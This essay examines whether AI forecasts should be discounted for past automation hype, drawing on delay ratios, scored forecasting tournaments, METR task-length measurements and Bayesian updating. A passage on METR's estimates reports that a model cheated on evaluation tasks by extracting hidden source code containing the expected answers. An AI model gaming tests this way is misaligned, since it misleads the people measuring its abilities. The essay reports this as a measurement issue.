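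Generality is the most plausible difference of this kind. Flippy fries food and a word processor handles text, so automating another task meant building another product. A single language model can take notes, draft letters and write software. This weakens Hanson's assumption that displacement will stay spread out over time, because one improvement could make a machine good enough for many jobs at once. But generality does not make robot arms cheap or settle who is liable for mistakes. Current AI therefore differs from earlier automation much more in capability than in displacement, and more in office work than in kitchens.

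Today's forecasts also differ from one another. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell's Teapot* cites Elon Musk's statement in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence could arrive in 2026. Musk sells AI and has a poor record with dates, so this forecast belongs with the robotaxi promises. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports a survey of hundreds of industry experts in which 75% expected slower growth or losses in white-collar jobs by 2030. That prediction is milder and comes from a broader group, and Musk's missed deadlines are weak evidence against it.

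Examining a forecast itself may work better than grouping it with earlier ones. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied AI for less than 15 hours in the 1950s or 60s, he might well have believed the optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with doubters such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He also considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI's methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that hindsight makes this easy to believe. If he is right, people could have found the flaws in the early forecasts without any record of past failures.

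### Three ways to discount a forecast

"Discounting" a forecast can mean three corrections. Suppose a company says in December 2026 that AI will handle all routine calls at a large bank within three years.

**Moving the date** means keeping the prediction but giving it a later date, such as 2032 instead of 2029. This makes sense if similar predictions usually come true, but late by a similar factor.

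**Widening the range** means allowing for larger errors in both directions. Someone who expected the event between 2028 and 2030 might change this to between 2027 and 2040. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this correction for AI timelines. A 1959 estimate by I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked on early computers, shows why it is needed. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which is a range of only 13 to 30 years, even though nobody knew how to build one.

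**Trusting the speaker less** means changing one's view only slightly in response to the prediction. Suppose the company needs investors whether or not the system is three years away, so it would make this announcement with 90% probability if the claim were true and 80% probability if it were false. The announcement is then only 1.125 times as probable if the claim is true, so a reader who had given the claim a 10% chance should now give it about 11%. A worthless prediction gives the reader no reason to change their estimate, but people tired of hype often treat one as evidence that the event won't happen.

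### Working out a delay ratio

The size of the first correction depends on the delay ratio. If an event hasn't happened, the time that has passed so far gives a minimum ratio. These are the ratios for the dated predictions in the three cases, leaving out those that are not yet due and the burger machine that its makers presented as already working:

| Kind of claim | Prediction | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Delay ratio |
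|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scanning and voice recognition replace keying (Roessner's team, 1984) | 8 | Longer, date unclear | More than 1 |
| Capability | Cars that drive anywhere without help (Musk, July 2020) | 0.5 | At least 5.5 | At least 11 |
| Deployment | No any-address driverless taxi before 2032 (Brooks, 2018) | At least 14 | 7, if remote help is acceptable | At most 0.5 |
| Deployment | Office terminals (Pake, 1975) | 20 | About 20 | About 1 |
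| Deployment | Public rides in self-driving cars (Brin, 2012) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Deployment | A large service without steering wheels (Ford, 2016) | 5 | At least 10 | At least 2 |
| Deployment | A robotaxi service in dense cities (General Motors, 2017) | About 2 | About 4.5 | A little over 2 |
| Deployment | Burger robots in 50 CaliBurgers (Miso, 2017) | 2 to 3 | At least 9 | At least 3 |
| Deployment | One million robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | 1.7 | At least 7.6 | At least 4.5 |
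| Displacement | Clerical share down to 12.4% (Leontief and Duchin, 1984) | 11 | At least 16 (not reached by 2000) | At least 1.5 |
| Displacement | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars (Zimmer, 2016) | 5 | At least 10 | At least 2 |

Three of the seven deployment predictions have not come true, so nobody can calculate their average delay. The median ratio can still be calculated because four of the ratios are known well enough. It is a little over 2 if Ford's prediction never comes true, and it could not be below 2. Applying a ratio of 2 to the bank's phone calls turns three years into six and moves the date to the end of 2032.

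Without the three unfulfilled predictions, the median falls to about 1.3, and the date moves only to late 2030. Studying only events that eventually happened therefore makes forecasters look much better than they were.

A factor of two is only a rough guide. Five of the seven deployment predictions are about self-driving cars, and most came from companies with something to sell. Very short predicted waits also inflate the ratios. Musk's ratio of 11 comes from a predicted wait of six months, so it doesn't justify multiplying a ten-year forecast by 11.

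### Different discounts for capability and displacement

The bank example contains three claims: AI may become able to handle the calls, the bank may use it for all of them, and the bank may then cut its call-centre staff by half.

For the capability claim, the best correction is to widen the range. The two capabilities in the table arrived later than predicted, and so did a computer world chess champion, which Simon predicted in 1957 would take at most ten years. It took 40, a delay ratio of 4. But the scan-reading ability Hinton predicted seems to have taken at most twice as long as he forecast, and Handel notes that even AI experts were often surprised by how fast the field improved in the 2010s. Doubling every predicted wait would have made forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress even less accurate.

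For forecasts of job displacement, it probably makes more sense to lower the probability that the losses happen at all than to move the date later. Moving the date would only make sense if the losses were going to come eventually, and neither of the displacement predictions in the table has come true so far. Jobs for radiologists, truck drivers and fast-food workers increased after people predicted that they would disappear.

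A reader can be confident about what AI will be able to do and still doubt that it will soon remove the jobs. Suppose the reader gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to handle the bank's calls by 2029. The reader also gives a 50% chance that, if it can, the bank will use it for all of them by then, and a 20% chance that, if the bank does, it will halve its staff by the same date. The probability of the job losses is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. If a convincing test raises the first figure to 90%, that probability rises only to 9%.

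The automation record is also most informative about the later steps, because they depend on costs, customers and managers as well as software. If banks start replacing whole call centres within months of a successful test, the 50% and 20% figures for those steps should both go up.

### Counting the record twice

A forecaster who knows about the failed predictions may already have allowed for them. Muehlhauser describes several AI researchers doing so. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said in 1977 that progress would take "five to 500 years". The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where researchers warned colleagues against promising too much.

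If a forecaster has already corrected for the record of late deployments and a reader applies the same correction, the reader counts that record twice. Suppose a forecaster's technical evidence alone points to a 50% chance that some AI system will be in wide use by 2030. Because past deployments were late, the forecaster divides the odds by three, from 1:1 to 1:3, or 25%. A reader sees the 25%, remembers the late robotaxis, and divides the odds by three again, to 1:9, or 10%.

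Suppose a forecaster has already lowered a probability to 25% to account for past failures, and a reader lowers it again to 10% for the same reason. If the forecaster's 25% was right, the reader's average Brier score over many such forecasts would be 0.21, worse than the 0.19 of someone who accepted the 25%. Readers can make the same mistake with dates. If the forecaster doubles an estimate of three years to six, a reader who doubles it again expects to wait twelve.

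Before discounting a forecast, a reader needs to know how the forecaster arrived at it. A forecast based on how long similar technologies took already allows for past delays, but a sales promise probably doesn't. Many forecasters don't explain their reasoning. If they have made enough forecasts with probabilities, though, a reader can use their scores to check whether they still expect events too early.

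## What scored AI forecasts show about correction for hype

Since 2019 several organisations have collected AI forecasts with dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to check which way the forecasters erred. This helps to show whether they had already corrected for past hype, in which case discounting their forecasts for it again would count it twice.

Forecasts that ignore past hype should be consistently too early. Forecasts that correct for it properly should err about equally in both directions, and those that overcorrect should be too late. For a quantity such as a test score, a forecast is too early if it predicts a higher score than AI reaches by the deadline.

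The direction of the error is easiest to see when forecasters give probabilities for a range of outcomes. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the best AI system will score below 60% on a test by December, and a 90% chance that it will score below 80%. If it scores 80%, that result is at the forecast's 90th percentile, so progress was faster than the forecaster expected. If a forecaster is unbiased, the outcomes of many questions will spread evenly across the percentiles, with half above the 50th.

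People can predict dates that are too late because they discount hype, assume next year will resemble this one, or start from an old figure, so the direction of an error isn't enough to identify its cause. Someone who answered every question with a discount suited to claims about job losses would also predict capability gains too late.

### Opposite errors on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser studied past AI hype, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus. The tournament offered prize money for questions that looked from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared these outcomes with Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed.

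Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions, because the outcomes were spread evenly enough over the forecast percentiles. On that result alone, the forecasters seem to have corrected for hype about right, but their errors differed among the four groups of questions. AI systems improved faster than forecast on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what they can do. Computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly below forecast, but chance could explain that.

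The overall result therefore hid errors in opposite directions. Metaculus was too late on capability and too early on some related indicators, roughly as the automation record would suggest. Prieto is cautious about this reading because some of the indicators have little to do with AI. One question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

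The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them scored better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range, but their average score was well below Metaculus's average for all questions of this type. The forecasts that were too high were often far too high. When the outcome fell below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would have been four times as common as outcomes below the 10th.

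Earlier data give little sign of a general bias. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Prieto also checked 34 questions from a separate Metaculus series and found no bias. Top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered those questions in late 2019 and early 2020. Most of the tournament's questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so these results are mainly evidence about forecasters before the generative AI boom.

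### Too late on AI and too early on green technology

The strongest evidence that forecasters predicted developments too late comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). They made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025.

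Four of the outcomes concerned AI capability. Three involved the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
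|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages appear to be the probabilities that forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. If so, an unbiased forecaster would average 50%, not 100%, and both groups were well below that. If the four outcomes were unrelated, an unbiased group would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. All four depended on better language models, though, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. Still, it seems clear that the superforecasters expected AI progress to come later than it did.

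The same people expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times that amount, and the median expert 60 times.

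A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain why these forecasters expected AI progress later than it came. A language model only has to pass a test once, whereas cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture require companies to build expensive plants. This difference matters for the automation record because cost also held back burger robots. Two green technologies are too few to establish a rule, but the forecasters seem to have overestimated how quickly those technologies would progress, which is the classic mistake of hype, and underestimated how quickly AI would.

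Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

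The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that forecasters should be careful about adjusting a trend for hype. A trend line is not raised out of enthusiasm or lowered because of past disappointments, and whatever adjustments these forecasters made did not, on average, improve on it. The result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

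### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expect AI to transform the world soon are presumably the most likely to ignore past hype. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people for a survey about 2025, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

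If these forecasters had simply been carried away, they would have been too early on nearly everything, but they weren't:

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Figure when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
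| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Its accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck, because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% too low, and the median of the later ones about 10% too high.

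Forecasters missed revenue by the most, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from $6.4 billion.

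Revenue measures how much people pay to use AI, so this is an error about deployment. It runs in the opposite direction from the executives' errors about robotaxis, because even people with unusually high expectations of AI predicted this revenue too late. They predicted public concern too early, although Epoch AI suspects that many picked a round number.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. Seven questions are too few to judge the respondents' calibration, because everyone who answers a question faces the same outcome, so one surprising result can make the whole group look overconfident.

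People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally well. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So a bold long-range prediction isn't a good reason to dismiss the same person's forecasts for the coming year.

### Robotaxi rides by 2030

Participants in the AI Digest survey volunteered, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was designed to include experts whom policymakers might consult. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: widely cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and specialists in AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer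 the same questions, on topics ranging from electricity use to famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so researchers can score their uncertainty as well as their best guess. Panellists also write down their reasons. In the first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

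Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The experts may be correcting for hype, or they may just disagree with the companies on technical grounds.

In answer to one of the panel's deployment questions, the median expert predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median forecast was 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters. Even the experts' forecast is far more cautious than Zimmer's 2016 forecast for Lyft.

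To go from 0.27% to 20% in six years, the share has to roughly double every year. Waymo's rides doubled in the eleven months to March 2026. At that pace they would have reached nearly 800,000 a week by mid-November, but FutureSearch's estimate is 550,000 to 700,000. The superforecasters' 8% requires growth of about 76% a year, which would have produced about 720,000 rides a week by the same date.

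The public's 12% would have required about 750,000, so on this rough calculation all three groups' forecasts look too early so far. But eight slow months are weak evidence about a date four years away. The share also depends on other companies' rides and on how many ride-hailing trips Americans take in total.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The panel forecast task length for the end of 2026, and the measured value came close to that forecast within weeks. The forecast uses a scale from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, has an AI system attempt them all, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The "80% time horizon" is the task length, in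 human expert time, at which the curve gives the system an 80% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had reported was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast, and the experts' forecast was only about 10% higher, with more than seven months of the year left.

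METR updated the measure on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% time horizon, it has to be converted before it can be compared with the panel's forecast.

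GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% one. At that ratio, a 50% time horizon of a 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% time horizon of about 7 hours. If the 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 11 hours by late November. Both estimates are rough, but each is at least twice what the experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, but AI may have reached it already.

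The exact figures depend heavily on METR's choices. In June, METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The model cheated by, for example, extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

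The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The panel's forecast concerned the harder part of the scale, and AI still advanced faster there than the panel expected, so this finding doesn't explain the panel's error.

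### Forecasters who were too early on task length

Some people expected the task length to grow even faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and soon surpassing people. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gave GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes, and another commenter pointed out that one of the scenario's curves reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. The longest 80% time horizon was still only 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching 4 hours was supposed to take about nine months from the scenario's publication but took at least thirteen, a delay ratio of at least 1.4.

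In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but by less than those arguments implied.

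Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, seems to have forecast too low and then too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and made a new guess of more than 100 hours. The work week that Faisal reports is well above the first forecast and well below the second, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

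A more basic objection is that these forecasts predict the wrong quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. According to Faisal's account of these figures, the 80% time horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's scale were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

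Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they have clear instructions and a program can check whether they were done correctly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. People who expected the benchmark results later than they came may therefore have been closer to the truth about how much work AI can take over.

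### Comparing different groups

Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI advances much later than they came, while respondents to the AI Digest survey were close on most benchmarks. The survey may have done better because it recruited people who already expected rapid progress, rather than because forecasters learned from their mistakes. Its respondents also forecast only about a year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead, which gives a mistaken growth rate more time to produce a large error.

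Researchers also scored different kinds of forecasts. Prieto used Metaculus's combined forecasts, which tend to be more accurate than individual ones, while the Forecasting Research Institute examined individual forecasts as well as medians. Even two accurate groups could get different results if one answered questions mostly about benchmarks and the other mostly about papers and supercomputers.

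Superforecasters took part in both the 2022 tournament and the expert panel, which makes them the closest to a constant group. In 2022 they gave the four AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did. By 2026 their median forecast of task length was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected 8-hour tasks two years sooner. Superforecasters may have corrected their earlier error, but the individuals and questions were not all the same. The panel will allow a better test because it surveys the same people again, and many of them have already revised their views.

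### The reasons forecasters gave

Written reasons are the most direct evidence of whether forecasters correct for past hype, but only a minority of respondents to the AI Digest survey gave any. Those whose Cybench forecasts were too low argued that the tasks were hard, or that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On OSWorld, cautious forecasters thought language models would struggle with images. On revenue, people mostly extended past growth. In the reasons Epoch AI describes, no forecaster cites the record of failed automation predictions.

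A forecast can be too low without any discount for hype, as Cotra's was. Cotra began with the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure to 24 because progress might have sped up. Progress sped up by more than this increase allowed for.

People may allow for hype without mentioning it. Someone who considers fivefold revenue growth but forecasts threefold may be remembering earlier booms. Researchers could use the expert panel's 1.7 million words of written reasons to compare the forecasts of panellists who mention missed deadlines or AI winters with those of panellists who don't, and see which group is more accurate.

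### The direction of the error by type of question

| Kind of question | Forecast | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Metaculus benchmarks | Too late |
| Capability | Four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament | Too late |
| Capability | Five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey | Two close, two too late, one too early |
| Capability | The expert panel's task length for the end of 2026 | Almost certainly too late |
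| Capability | *AI 2027*'s task length for the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Deployment | AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Too late |
| Deployment | Share of ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Not due; growth currently too slow |
| Related indicators | Computing power and research papers on Metaculus | Too early |
| Related indicators | Public concern about technology in 2025 | Too early |

These results don't suggest that forecasters ignore hype, since they would then have been too early on capability and revenue as well. They also don't suggest that forecasters overcorrect for hype uniformly. Broad groups of forecasters have more often been too late than too early on capability, so discounting their forecasts further would usually have made them worse. The exceptions came mostly from people who expected progress to accelerate sharply.

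The evidence on deployment is much thinner, coming from two questions, which are too few to establish a general tendency. Revenue grew faster than people expected, while robotaxi rides are growing too slowly to meet the experts' forecast. None of the scored questions concerned displacement, where the automation record gives the strongest reason for doubt. In the expert panel's forecast on displacement, the median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

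## How scepticism learned from false alarms leads to underreaction

Forecasters have more often predicted dates for AI capabilities that were too late than too early, but they rarely mention failed automation predictions when they explain their numbers. People who have lived through several booms may still have learned to dismiss news about AI, even if they don't say so. Bayes' rule helps to work out which kinds of news they are right to dismiss.

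### When ignoring a warning is correct

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

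Suppose someone gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1:19, that a machine will be able to do most of the work in some occupation within five years. An expert then warns that such a machine is coming. If experts give this warning 90% of the time when the machine is coming (the hit rate) and 10% of the time when it isn't (the false alarm rate), the likelihood ratio is 9. The warning therefore raises the odds to 9:19, a probability of about 32%.

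Now suppose the listener has learned from past booms that experts also give the warning 90% of the time when no such machine is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener should ignore the warning and stay at 5%, however sincere the expert is.

But nobody can establish a false alarm rate of 90% just by remembering failed warnings. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the machine is coming in 50. The good expert warns in 45 of those, and in 95 of the other 950. So 95 of the 140 warnings, or 68%, are false, even though each warning should raise the odds ninefold. The worthless expert, with a false alarm rate of 90%, gives 900 warnings, of which 95% are false. A listener who knows only that most warnings came to nothing can't tell which expert is speaking. The good expert gives no warning in most of the cases where nothing is coming, but people don't remember those cases.

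By Hanson's dates, concern about automation boomed in four or five of the nine decades from the 1930s to the 2010s, and none of the nine brought mass job losses. That suggests a false alarm rate of about 50%. If concern would boom in 90% of decades that did bring mass job losses, a new boom should raise a 5% estimate of their probability to about 9%. The count is crude, but it suggests that a boom is still some evidence of coming job losses, though weak.

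A false alarm rate also describes a particular kind of speaker. Executives with cars to sell have a terrible record of predicting when robotaxis will arrive, but that record is a poor guide to how reliable a survey of forecasters is.

### Evidence that does not depend on the speaker

A listener goes wrong by applying the same discount to evidence that doesn't depend on who announces it. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the machine on a sample of the occupation's real work, and it passes. If a pass is nine times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the listener should go from 5% to 32%, even after rightly ignoring the expert. The expert's record doesn't affect how often the laboratory passes machines that don't work, so a listener who thinks "I've heard this before" and stays at 5% has underreacted.

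The mistake grows as evidence accumulates. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, multiply the odds by 81, from 1:19 (5%) to 81:19 (81%). Someone who averages the 32% that each result supports alone stays at 32%. Piccione and Rubinstein argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people do fail to see that two weak positive signals of a rare event together make strong evidence. The likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent, so two tests with similar questions may deserve little more weight than one.

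A product in use is also hard for a promoter to fake. Passengers in San Francisco can see that nobody is in the driver's seat of a Waymo, and Musk's missed deadlines are no reason to doubt what they see.

When an AI system passes a test, the result is much weaker evidence about job losses than about the system's capability, so someone who barely changes their mind about job losses has not necessarily underreacted.

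### When the company runs the test

A company's own benchmark result is harder to classify, because it depends partly on the system and partly on what the company chose to publish. Suppose a system that can do the job has a 90% chance of a good score on any one test, and a system that can't has a 10% chance. A company that runs five independent tests and publishes only its best score will have a good score to publish 41% of the time if the system can't do the job (1 − 0.9⁵), and almost always if it can. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.4, so a listener who initially gave the system a 5% chance of being able to do the job should raise that to about 11%.

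The right response is therefore to discount the benchmark without ignoring it. The size of the discount depends on how much the company controlled. The ratio would go back to 9 if the company had named the test in advance and committed to publishing whatever score it got, or if outsiders repeated the test with questions the company had never seen. If the company had trained the system on the test questions, even 2.4 would be too high.

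Some scepticism about companies' claims is necessary. Momentum Machines' burger machine, for example, was far slower when it opened to the public than the company had first claimed. Outside testers also make choices that affect their results, such as whether to count cheating as success, which METR has to decide. Readers should find out who chose the scoring rule and whether they chose it before seeing the score.

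### Noticing that the world has changed

People's answers often differ from the correct one given by Bayes' rule, even when no promoter is involved. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) opens with two companies that misjudged whether their industry was changing. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and its slow response contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray-based manufacturing method and committed significant resources to it, but the industry never made the switch.

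In a controlled experiment, Massey and Wu had people watch a computer draw red and blue balls. The computer started with a mostly red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew this chance and the contents of both urns, so they had enough information to work out the right answer. Massey and Wu varied how clear the signals were, from urns split 60/40 to 90/10, and how unstable the situation was, with a 2% to 20% chance of switching per draw.

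They expected people to react mainly to the balls and too little to the system producing them, a tendency they call system neglect. A blue ball is strong evidence of a switch if the urns are very different and switches are common, but weak evidence if the urns are similar and switches are rare. People who react similarly in both cases will underreact in unstable settings with clear signals and overreact in stable settings with noisy ones.

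In their first experiment, 40 participants at the University of Chicago estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. After a blue ball in the clearest and most unstable condition, they typically raised their estimate by 11.6 percentage points, when the correct increase was 23.1. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they raised it by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. As predicted, the shortfall in percentage points was much larger where the signals were clear, but people underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall as a share of the correct increase was slightly larger in the noisy condition. A statistical model fitted to all the answers supports system neglect better than this comparison does.

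The second experiment, with 32 students, is more convincing because Massey and Wu matched sequences that deserved the same answer. Three red balls followed by three blue ones look like a switch, and with 60/40 urns and a 5% chance of switching, the probability of one is 41%. Red, red, blue, red, blue, red doesn't look like a switch, but with 80/20 urns and a 15% chance of switching, the probability is also 41%. Participants tended to overestimate the probability in noisy, stable conditions and underestimate it in clear, unstable ones. Of 27 comparisons between conditions, 23 were in the predicted order.

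In the third experiment, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the clearest and most unstable condition, they waited on average until the chance of a switch had reached 90%, but in the noisiest and most stable condition, they began when it was 11%.

These results fit a familiar story about AI, in which the field produced ambiguous demonstrations and few real breaks for decades, and people got excited too easily. If breaks have since become common and test results clear, people who react as they did before will be too slow. But Massey and Wu's participants knew the chance of a switch, whereas nobody knows the chance of a break in AI. If someone accepts that the test results are clear but still thinks real breaks are rare, system neglect does not firmly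 predict whether they will overreact or underreact.

### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern without any change of regime. They told 500 people recruited online about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants stated the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence from almost worthless to very strong by changing the mix of suits.

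Nearly everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Overreaction gave way to underreaction where a card pointed to the right deck about 64% of the time. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, probably because they rarely used weak signals.

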